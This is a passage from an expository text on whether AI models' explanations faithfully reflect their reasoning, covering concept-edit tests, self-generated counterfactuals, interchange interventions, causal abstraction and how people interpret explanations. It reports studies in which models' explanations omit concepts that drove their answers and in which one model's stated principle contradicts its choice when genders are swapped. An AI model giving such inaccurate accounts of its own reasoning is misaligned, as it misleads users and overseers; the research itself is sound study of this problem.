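A model's explanations can score high and still omit a concept that affected its answers. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale, although only 2% of its explanations cited wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. The correlation was high because the explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect. So knowing which concepts the explanations omit is more useful than knowing the score.

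One of the medical questions was about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

### Causes that work together

Changing one concept at a time can miss real causes. Suppose a 65-year-old with our applicant's income and history, but a debt of 3, applies to the bank that refuses everyone over 60. His age and his debt are each enough to get him refused. If only one of them is changed, he is still refused, so each has a measured effect of zero, and a letter that correctly cites both would look unfaithful.

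Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to single-concept edits because models may respond to combinations of concepts. They also found that applying Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent records. They instead compare real records that differ in at most two features.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanation methods, handles related concepts differently. It generates texts from a known structural causal model. When it changes a concept, it also changes the concepts that depend on it before generating the new text. This is more realistic, but an effect no longer shows that the model uses the concept itself. Suppose that people with higher incomes move to richer areas. At the bank that uses postcode instead of income, a raise could then get someone approved by changing her postcode, so income would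 have an effect even though the model ignores it.

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. The ability to make such predictions is called simulatability. With the explanations, the predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors.

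However, 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. In most of the other cases they examined, though, sex, race and similar features were not the most associated with misleading explanations. In the income task, the most associated features were education and occupation, which suggests that the models often had trouble describing how they used relevant information, rather than that they were hiding something.

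A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence about faithfulness. That is a good reason not to read much into the car example alone, but variation between runs explains less of the overall result. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and estimated that someone who knew each model's most likely answers could have removed 78% and 91% of the errors. The explanations removed about 35% for both models.

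Explanations of a model's answers can improve predictions even when a different model writes them. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the original explanations removed 35.9% of the prediction errors and the replacements removed 31.7%. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Even if they are right, a model from another family provided around nine-tenths of the benefit using only the case and the answer.

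Tests of this kind can also be used to train models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for mentioning an inserted factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. Without the "only if", a model could satisfy the rule by mentioning every inserted factor, including those that had no effect.

### Counterfactuals that models give about themselves

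Researchers can also ask a model what change to the input would have changed its answer. They then submit the changed input, called a counterfactual, in a new conversation and check whether the answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduced checks of this kind and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

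A counterfactual can be true and still contain almost no information about the model. "With an income of 3, you would have been approved" is true of our applicant, but anyone who knows that banks like high incomes could have written it. The useful number is −0.25, the income at which the decision changes. Below that, the counterfactual is false, as in "with an income of −0.4, you would have been approved."

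Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how close language models get to that line. They built three small datasets containing every combination of a few features. In one, for example, the model decides from a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether it costs more than $1.5 million. There were at most 1,936 cases in each dataset, so they could ask a model about all of them and find the nearest one with the opposite answer. For each counterfactual that changed the answer, they calculated

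excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest case that changes the answer

on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance between any two cases.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models usually gave one that worked, including 97% of the time on the income dataset. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three datasets, but its counterfactuals changed more than necessary, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would push a house over $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, an answer that requires knowledge of houses but not of how o3 itself values them.

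When asked for the *smallest* change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income dataset, only 36% of the counterfactuals changed the answer. Those that did were close to the decision boundary, with average excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. Across all models and datasets, 14.9% of the counterfactuals were the nearest possible, up from 2.9% without the instruction.

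Mayne and colleagues checked whether the failures had simpler causes. Unstable decisions don't explain them, since 91.4% of one model's failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which compared distances correctly at least 98% of the time. The researchers then read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The model didn't try to predict its own answer to the changed case in any of them. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

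Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got more encouraging results from text. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change the models' own classifications. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. They also made a greater share of their edits to words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

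This doesn't contradict the earlier study. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text an edit preserved, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show the edit was the smallest that would work. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a review would also change how most readers classify it, so making a successful edit may again require only general knowledge.

They also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The explanations became more plausible, because the edits were smaller and matched the human annotations better, but less faithful, because the edits changed the classification less often.

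### Swapping one internal state for another

Changing the input can't distinguish between models that give the same outputs by different steps. For example, one of the bank's two programs compares all three scores, while the other gives the same outputs by first checking whether income is above −0.25 and then comparing only the approval or the referral score with debt. If the bank used a neural network with these outputs, an engineer would have to look inside the network to find out which program it resembled.

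Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method for this, the *interchange intervention*. It takes an internal state from one run and puts it into another:

1. The engineer writes down a candidate algorithm and picks an intermediate variable, such as the answer to "is income above −0.25?".
2. She guesses which part of the network's activation holds this variable.
3. She runs the algorithm and the network on one case, the *source*, and saves the variable and that part of the activation.
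4. She runs both on another case, the *base*, but overwrites the variable and the matching part of the activation with the saved values.
5. She checks whether the two outputs agree, then repeats the procedure with many other pairs.

The share of pairs on which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Suppose the engineer thinks that a certain neuron encodes the answer to the income question. The base is our applicant, and the source is someone with an income of 0.5, a history of −1 and a debt of 0.8. The source's answer is "yes". When this answer is inserted, the algorithm computes an approval score of 1.0 for our applicant and approves her because the score exceeds her debt of 0.8.

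If the neuron holds the approval score, the network's output will differ from the one the engineer's guess implies. The source's approval score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 1.0, the same as our applicant's, so overwriting the neuron changes nothing and the network still refers her. The mismatch is evidence against the engineer's guess, even though the two programs agree about every ordinary application.

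This test is based on the theory of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's so that matching interventions have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from the definition Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019.

Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so overwriting a single neuron may not work. Geiger and colleagues' *distributed alignment search* learns an invertible map φ that expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of which are meant to hold the variable. If **h** is the base's activation and **s** the source's, the method computes φ(**h**), replaces the variable's coordinates with those from φ(**s**), and applies φ<sup>−1</sup> to return to the original coordinates. Training adjusts φ so that the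 network's outputs after this replacement match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, φ is linear and amounts to a rotation.

### From Austin to Sacramento

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a different kind of internal swap, which Šekrst and Geld treat as a good example of how to test an explanation. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of how the model's features influenced each other showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". A *feature* here is a part of the model's internal state that represents a concept, rather than an entry on a form.

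This suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento".

A reader can work out from the question that Dallas is in Texas, but can't tell whether the model used that fact or had learned to connect Dallas directly with Austin. If the model had relied only on a direct connection, replacing its Texas feature with a California one should not have produced California's capital. Suppressing the Texas feature alone would have been a weaker test, because many kinds of damage can stop a model from giving the right answer, but very few would make it answer "Sacramento".

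A feature can also contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause*, a preprint by the independent researcher Munigety (2026), studies GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". On average, the right name scored 3.73 higher than the wrong one. Removing a feature that responded to a particular name reduced this lead by 0.7, but when fifteen such features were removed at once, the model still preferred the right name 98% of the time. It was therefore partly true that the model answered as it did because of the feature, but false that the answer would change without it.

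Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, apply internal tests to a model's chain of thought. They have a model answer a question directly and again after writing out its reasoning. A *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, shows which features are active at the answer in both runs. The researchers remove these shared features from the direct run and measure

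Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

Across five models and four datasets, the two runs generally shared many features, but the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of Δp. An above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median Δp only from about 50% to 54%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, so the shared features do matter to the answer.

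It is less clear that the shared concepts have anything to do with the stated reasons. Wang and colleagues use only questions on which both runs give the same answer, and they take the activations from the point where the model commits to that answer. A feature that only represents the answer would be active in both runs, and removing it would make the answer less likely regardless of the written reasoning. They also found that shared concepts with large effects didn't always appear in the reasoning.

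### Features that belong to another model

The Dallas experiment has its own weakness, because the features did not come from Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph using a *replacement model*, which had learned to imitate Claude but whose components were easier to see. Šekrst and Geld point out that the graph is first of all an explanation of this replacement. It applies to Claude only if the replacement works in the same way, and two mechanisms can match on every tested output but still work differently, as the bank's two programs do.

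Lindsey and colleagues made the swap in Claude itself and read the new answer from Claude's output. If the replacement model had misrepresented how Claude worked, its predictions would tend to fail in this test. The test only partly solves the problem, because the features they manipulated still came from the replacement model.

An intervention can also work through a *dormant pathway*, one that the model doesn't normally use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about these pathways. Makelov and colleagues warned that a method like distributed alignment search may activate them and so misrepresent the model's usual mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That is enough for an engineer who wants to change the output, but it doesn't help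 our applicant, who wants to know what happened when the model processed her form.

### Several explanations that all pass

Méloux and colleagues asked whether two incompatible explanations of the same network could both pass the tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't.

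The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed. For each circuit, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations that fit the activations, and found 536 on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, in 159 places altogether.

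Finding many circuits is weaker evidence than it seems. A part of the network that can do the job alone may not be the part that does it when the rest is present, just as either arsonist's match could have burned down the forest. The 159 results are more troubling because they passed a causal test on the intact network. But XOR has only four possible inputs if we ignore the noise the researchers added, so there are only sixteen combinations of base and source. A wrong explanation can more easily pass a test with so few cases.

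But the number of possible explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Nobody can run this kind of exhaustive search on a large language model, so we don't know how many explanations would fit one.

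Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needs only to be useful, not unique. Whether this reply works depends on what the explanation is used for. Descriptions of the bank's two programs are equally good for predicting who gets approved, but they give different predictions about what happens when an engineer changes the constant in the referral formula. She can, however, find out which description is right by making the change and running the program.

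For people who want a single explanation, preferring the simplest isn't enough, because simplicity didn't single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Neither proposal guarantees a single explanation, and they acknowledge that this may be unattainable.

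### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues found a more basic problem with causal abstraction. Its definition doesn't require the map φ to be linear, and they prove that without some such restriction, *any* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network that solves it. The theorem uses the kind of abstraction that researchers test in practice, where the inserted states come from runs on other inputs. Its main assumptions are that:

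- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The second assumption makes text inversion possible. If an activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the output that the algorithm would give after a swap, then return an activation that makes the network produce it. The accuracy will be perfect, but only because the map itself computes the algorithm.

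This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave untrained language models with random weights sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Using a non-linear map, they matched an algorithm for the task to these models with an interchange intervention accuracy of almost 100%. They also matched it to trained models that were too small to learn the task.

The choice of map can change where a variable seems to be. In another experiment, a small network's task was to classify whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, information about the separate pairs seemed to become hard to find in the third layer, but non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer.

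The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, as Geiger and colleagues did. On the sentences about names, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the model had finished training, so they did distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks don't always do so, which means a linear search could miss a variable that the network uses.

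The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. This offers only limited reassurance, because Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to train their maps. The theorem casts less doubt on the Dallas experiment, where nobody trained a map to make the swap produce "Sacramento". The features came from a replacement model trained only to imitate Claude, so the swap could easily have failed.

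Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, where a complex enough classifier may memorise the answers. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but say that none settled it. Comparing accuracy with complexity does seem informative here, because simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as the language model learned the task. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control, as it was for saliency maps. If the same kind of map fits the algorithm to the copy just as well, the match with the trained network is no evidence of what that network learned.

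## What people learn about causes from an explanation

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still give its reader a false idea of the model. The applicant's letter cites one cause, and she has to work out the rest, such as whether a higher income would be enough and whether anything else on her form mattered. She will probably read the letter as if a person had chosen which cause to mention, so her conclusions depend on how people normally make that choice.

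### Which cause people mention

Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that when nobody names a foil, people compare the event with what normally happens and cite whatever was abnormal. The wording of the question can change the comparison. In 1989, Ann McGill asked people why they or their best friends had chosen a university subject. Adding "in particular" after the person or the subject in the question drew attention to whichever one it followed.

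People don't always cite the abnormal cause, though. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, showed participants animations of two balls rolling towards a third. Each had to get past a blocker. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. In one version, both balls had to get through to knock the third ball through a gate, and in the other, either ball was enough. Participants then watched both balls get through and chose which one to cite as the reason the third ball went through the gate.

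A second scenario used a broken rule instead of an unlikely event. Two employees came into an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. It took two people to set off the detector in one version and only one in the other. Across both scenarios, 89% of participants cited the abnormal cause (the unlikely ball or the disobedient employee) when both causes were needed, but only 32% did when either was enough.

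People also like to cite causes that nobody has observed. In an experiment with 284 participants, *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) found that people inferred hidden causes from the available evidence and then cited them more often than a computational model predicted. The paper suggests that people do this because it saves the listener the work of inferring the cause. This resembles Halpern and Pearl's requirement that an explanation tell the asker something new, but the explainers in this experiment didn't know the cause for certain either.

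### Predicting the reader's foil

A contrastive explanation can answer the wrong question if the reader never considered its foil. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the foil instead of asking the reader for it. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, with advice from an AI system. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates, but a model trained on other people's answers predicts that many people would choose resistance training.

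In the contrastive explanation, participants read that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. In the one-sided explanation, they read every point in favour of pilates, including its moderate intensity and indoor setting. To find the contrast, the researchers scored how well each exercise suited Natalie and subtracted one set of scores from the other, much as we subtracted the approval score from the referral score.

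The 628 participants each did five tasks alone, fourteen with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. The last five measured what they had learned. The scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| Help during the middle tasks | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
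| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

Only the predicted foil led to significantly more learning than the one-sided explanation. The evidence that it beat a random foil was weaker (p = 0.09), possibly because even a random exercise was a fairly sensible option. Using participants' own choices as foils didn't work better, which is odd because those are exactly the foils they had in mind. This may be because those participants got the AI's advice only after committing to an answer. They also felt less competent than participants who got contrastive explanations before deciding.

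Participants may also have learned more from contrastive explanations than from one-sided ones partly because the contrastive ones contained more of an expert's knowledge. GPT-4 wrote both kinds using the AI's choice and the character's description, but for the contrastive ones it also received a list of the ways in which each exercise was better, calculated from the expert's judgements.

The contrastive explanations didn't help people notice bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI help got 14% of answers right, compared with 29% for people working alone. They followed the wrong suggestion about as often whichever kind of explanation they saw. In these cases the foil was a worse choice than the AI's suggestion, so the contrast made a poor suggestion look good.

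The final tasks measured what these participants had learned about exercise, not about the AI, because they had to choose the best exercise rather than predict the AI's suggestion. The AI was simulated. It used the expert's judgements on ten of the fourteen tasks, and on the other four it suggested a wrong exercise that ordinary people were likely to choose. But the contrast always came from the expert's judgements, even on the four tasks where those judgements hadn't produced the suggestion. So some of the explanations were unfaithful, and participants couldn't tell which.

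This doesn't matter much to someone who wants to get better at recommending exercises. It matters more to our applicant, because she could learn a lot about lending from such explanations without learning why this bank had referred her. She also could not rely on feeling that she understood. In the exercise study, people's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they had learned.

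Buçinca and colleagues tested only one task, with online workers and no follow-up. Predicted foils also helped some people more than others. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% of the final answers right, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The study used the same predicted foil for everyone, but people's choices of exercise varied widely, so predicting a foil for each person might work better.

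### A thatched roof and a drought

Why would people cite the abnormal cause in one situation and the normal one in another? Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, think it is because explainers try to be useful. They start with structural causal models, as Halpern and Pearl did, but add a model of the conversation. It has three stages:

1. A *literal listener* hears "because C" and rules out every possibility in which C is not a cause of the fact. He then chooses an action based on the possibilities that remain.
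2. A *speaker* predicts how this listener would react to each possible answer. She picks the answer that would lead him to the most rewarding action, allowing for the effort of saying and understanding it.
3. A *pragmatic listener* considers why the speaker picked that answer over the others, and updates his beliefs accordingly.

The goodness of an explanation is then the reward the pragmatic listener can expect after hearing it, minus the reward he could expect without it:

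goodness = Σ<sub>a</sub> P(a | explanation) R(a) − Σ<sub>a</sub> P(a | no explanation) R(a)

Here P(a) is the probability that he takes action a, and R(a) is what that action is worth given the true state of the world. A negative result means he would have been better off with no explanation.

In the main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby in another thatched house, asks Alice why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. Both are needed, but Bob considers four possibilities equally likely: only the thatch matters, only the drought matters, both are needed, or either is enough.

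Bob is wondering whether to replace his thatched roof. Replacing it is always worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch has nothing to do with fires, and −1 if it does.

Alice can say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Both answers are true, and they are equally informative because each rules out one of the four possibilities. The first is more useful to Bob, because his decision depends only on whether thatch causes fires.

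We can work out what Bob does by assuming, as Harding and colleagues do, that he usually but not always takes the better option. In their formula, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its expected reward, where β measures how consistently he picks the better option. If β is 1 and Alice always picks the more useful answer, the chances that Bob replaces his roof are:

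| Alice's answer | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | 73% | 73% |
| "Because there was a drought" | 58% | 27% |

The true answer about the drought slightly harms the literal listener, because it rules out the possibility that only the thatch matters and so makes keeping the roof look a little safer.

The pragmatic listener makes a much bigger mistake. Alice tells him about the drought, which was a real cause of the fire, but he assumes that a helpful speaker would have mentioned the thatch if it mattered at all. He wrongly concludes that thatch doesn't matter, and he will probably keep his thatched roof. Under the formula for goodness, the answer about the thatch scores 0.11 and the answer about the drought scores −0.35.

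With these rewards, the explanation affects Bob's choice only because he sometimes makes mistakes. If he always took the better option, he would replace his roof even without an explanation, since keeping it has an expected reward of −0.5. But if replacing the roof had a reward of −0.6, a Bob who never made mistakes would keep it unless Alice mentioned the thatch.

An explanation can be useful even when it cites a cause the listener already knew. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet his friend Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether having forgotten Charlie's birthday is another. Alice, who has time to mention only one cause, says, "Because you were late." Bob can infer that Charlie isn't cross about the birthday, because otherwise Alice would have mentioned it. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, Alice's answer doesn't count as an explanation,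 since Bob already knew he was late. Harding and colleagues see no need for a strict rule against citing known facts, because such facts are usually unhelpful.

Their account also suggests why people's choice of cause depends on whether both causes are needed. Alice often won't know why Bob is asking, so she might assume he wants to know what to change to prevent or produce similar fires. Suppose 20% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 80% of the time. If both are needed for a fire, changing a thatched roof makes a difference 80% of the time, while ending a drought makes a difference to only 20% of houses. So Alice should mention the thatch, which is the abnormal cause.

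If either a thatched roof or a drought is enough on its own, the figures are reversed. Changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, which is 20% of the time, while changing whether there is a drought makes a difference to the 80% of houses without thatch. Alice should now mention the drought, the normal cause. Kirfel and colleagues' participants did the same, although people might choose causes this way for other reasons.

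Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the speaker knows all the relevant facts and wants only to help. They leave to future work cases where the speaker is guessing or wants to hide something. They also assume that the listener already knows which factors are involved, though explanations are often most useful when they mention a factor the listener hadn't thought of.

These assumptions often fail for explanations of AI models. Activation oracles, for instance, usually answer even when they have little information, so a listener who assumes the answer is informed will read too much into it. Omissions can also mislead. When GPT-4o explained its answer about the bake sale by what the two men were doing, a reader could reasonably have concluded that their wealth was irrelevant. Bob made the same kind of inference about the birthday, but he could rely on Alice.

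### What people conclude from "because"

Kirfel and colleagues tested whether people make inferences like these. Suppose your flatmate Suzy has to pass both physiology and anatomy to get into medical school, and you remember that she is good at one and bad at the other, but not which. She tells you she got in because she passed anatomy. You would probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

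In the first experiment, 154 participants saw a scene like those described earlier, but nobody told them which of the two causes was abnormal. They learned that Ben, who had seen everything, explained the outcome by citing one of the two. They then used a slider to say whether that cause was normal (0) or abnormal (100). The average was 85 when both causes had been needed and 41 when either would have been enough. The second average is close to the midpoint of 50, so people drew a much weaker conclusion in that case.

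The second experiment reversed the task. Its 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal, but not whether both causes had been needed. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that both were needed, their average rating was 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

Kirfel and colleagues compare these averages with what Bayes' rule predicts. In this experiment, 87% of participants themselves cited the abnormal cause when both were needed, and 33% did when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand and Ben behaves like the participants, the probability that both causes were needed, given that he cited the abnormal one, is

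0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

This is very close to the participants' average of 74. When Ben cites the normal cause, the same rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues instead give 0.275, which looks close to the participants' average for that case. Participants drew the right kind of conclusion from the normal cause, but more cautiously than the rule's 0.16 would justify.

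People seemed to interpret Ben's explanation by considering what they would have said themselves. Most participants (80 of the 143) had cited the abnormal cause when both causes were needed and the normal cause when either was enough. For this group, Ben's choice of cause changed the average answer by 59 points. For the 44 who had cited the abnormal cause in both cases, the change was only 31 points. However, all the participants had made their own choices just before hearing Ben's, which may have encouraged them to think this way. They also had only two possibilities to consider, while a real applicant doesn't get a list of the rules her bank might be using.

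This habit can mislead people when explanations come from a machine. The 65-year-old with a debt of 3 applied to the bank that refuses everyone over 60. Suppose he knows that his age and debt both counted against him, but not whether either would have been enough for a refusal. The bank truthfully tells him in writing that it refused him because of his debt. A debt that high is far rarer than being over 60, so it is the abnormal cause. If he thinks like the participants in the second experiment, he will conclude that both causes were needed and that paying off the debt would change the bank's decision. But the bank would still refuse him because of his age.

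In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and Bramley (2024) tested how well people can infer the whole rule that determines an outcome. Participants saw the results of random draws from urns with different probabilities. Some also received explanations that cited the cause people would naturally select. This group got significantly closer to the true rule than participants who saw only the draws or whose explanations cited other relevant causes.

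In early results from this task, explanations that cited some other active cause made people's predictions less accurate than no explanation did, while explanations in general made people much more certain about the rule. If this holds more widely, it is a serious problem for automatic explanations, because a program that picks a true cause by some other standard could leave people more confident and less accurate. This may happen because hearing "because of A" makes people concentrate on A when they look for a rule. That process would be simpler than reasoning about the speaker's choices, but it would also depend on the speaker choosing well.

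### Predicting what the model will do next

Tests of simulatability, like the one Mayne and colleagues ran with language models as predictors, can also show what people have learned about a model. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had people predict models' outputs before and after seeing several kinds of explanation. The explanations clearly helped in only a few cases. For example, LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple model to the outputs around a single input, helped with tabular data. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help.

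An explanation can also improve predictions just by giving away the answer. "We think a human should look at your application" makes it easy to predict a referral, but contains no reason for one. Hase and other colleagues proposed a correction for this later in 2020. They first check whether a predictor can name the output from the explanation alone, without the input. If it can, the explanation *leaks* the answer. They then calculate how much the explanations improve accuracy in the leaking and non-leaking cases separately, and take the average:

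adjusted score = ½ (improvement when leaking + improvement when not leaking)

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. Overall, accuracy rises by 27 percentage points. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points. This reduces the credit for leaking but doesn't remove it, because the average still includes the 35-point gain from the leaking explanations.

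Another solution is to explain one output and ask people to predict the model's output for a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The explanation may not suggest an answer to other questions, such as whether bats can fly, and those questions aren't counted.

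The paper measures an explanation's *precision*, which is how often the predictions readers make from it are correct, and its *generality*, which is how varied the inputs are for which they can make predictions. For the loan model, "we refer people with your exact income, history and debt" would be perfectly precise but have almost no generality. "We refer people with below-average incomes" covers many more applicants but is sometimes wrong, because the model approves people with incomes between −0.25 and 0. If incomes follow a normal distribution and we ignore refusals, these people are about one in five of those the explanation covers. In the paper's tests of two GPT models, the models' explanations had low precision, and the more plausible ones were no more precise.

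*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows the 2023 paper in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with people or language models as the predictors. But an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful. Suppose the first bank tells everyone that it approves people from richer areas and refers the rest. This is false because the model doesn't use postcode, but postcode has a correlation of 0.8 with income. If both follow a normal distribution and we again ignore refusals, someone who predicted approval for every postcode value above −0.25 would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who always predicted approval.

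The false explanation therefore halves the reader's errors when the test uses ordinary applicants. It fails when the test includes pairs of forms that differ only in postcode, because the reader will expect different results and the model will give the same one. So whether simulatability measures faithfulness depends on the test inputs. If they are typical cases, an explanation can score well by citing anything that correlates with the real cause.

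The comparison also has to separate the explanation's effect from that of the predictor's other information. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares reasons that models write themselves with feature attributions put into words, does this in two phases. In both phases, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question about the same text. In the second, it also sees an explanation. An explanation that only repeats the model's answer can't improve the predictions, because the predictor already has that answer in the first phase.

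The 2026 study of users has a similar before-and-after design, and both people and language models make the predictions. It changes the questions in a more controlled way than earlier research, which had a language model write new ones. Testing people matters because they may draw conclusions that a language model wouldn't, such as the one Bob drew from what Alice left out.

Even with these precautions, better predictions don't necessarily come from information about the particular model. In Mayne and colleagues' test, explanations from a different model helped almost as much. Predictors may benefit just from having someone point out the important parts of a case.

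A harder test would keep the input the same and change the model. Suppose a reader gets letters from the first bank and the zero-weight bank about two applicants, and must then predict what each bank will do with a third applicant's form. She has no reason to predict different decisions if both letters only describe the applicants' incomes and debts, but she does if the first letter says that a higher income would have changed the result and the second says that income makes no difference.
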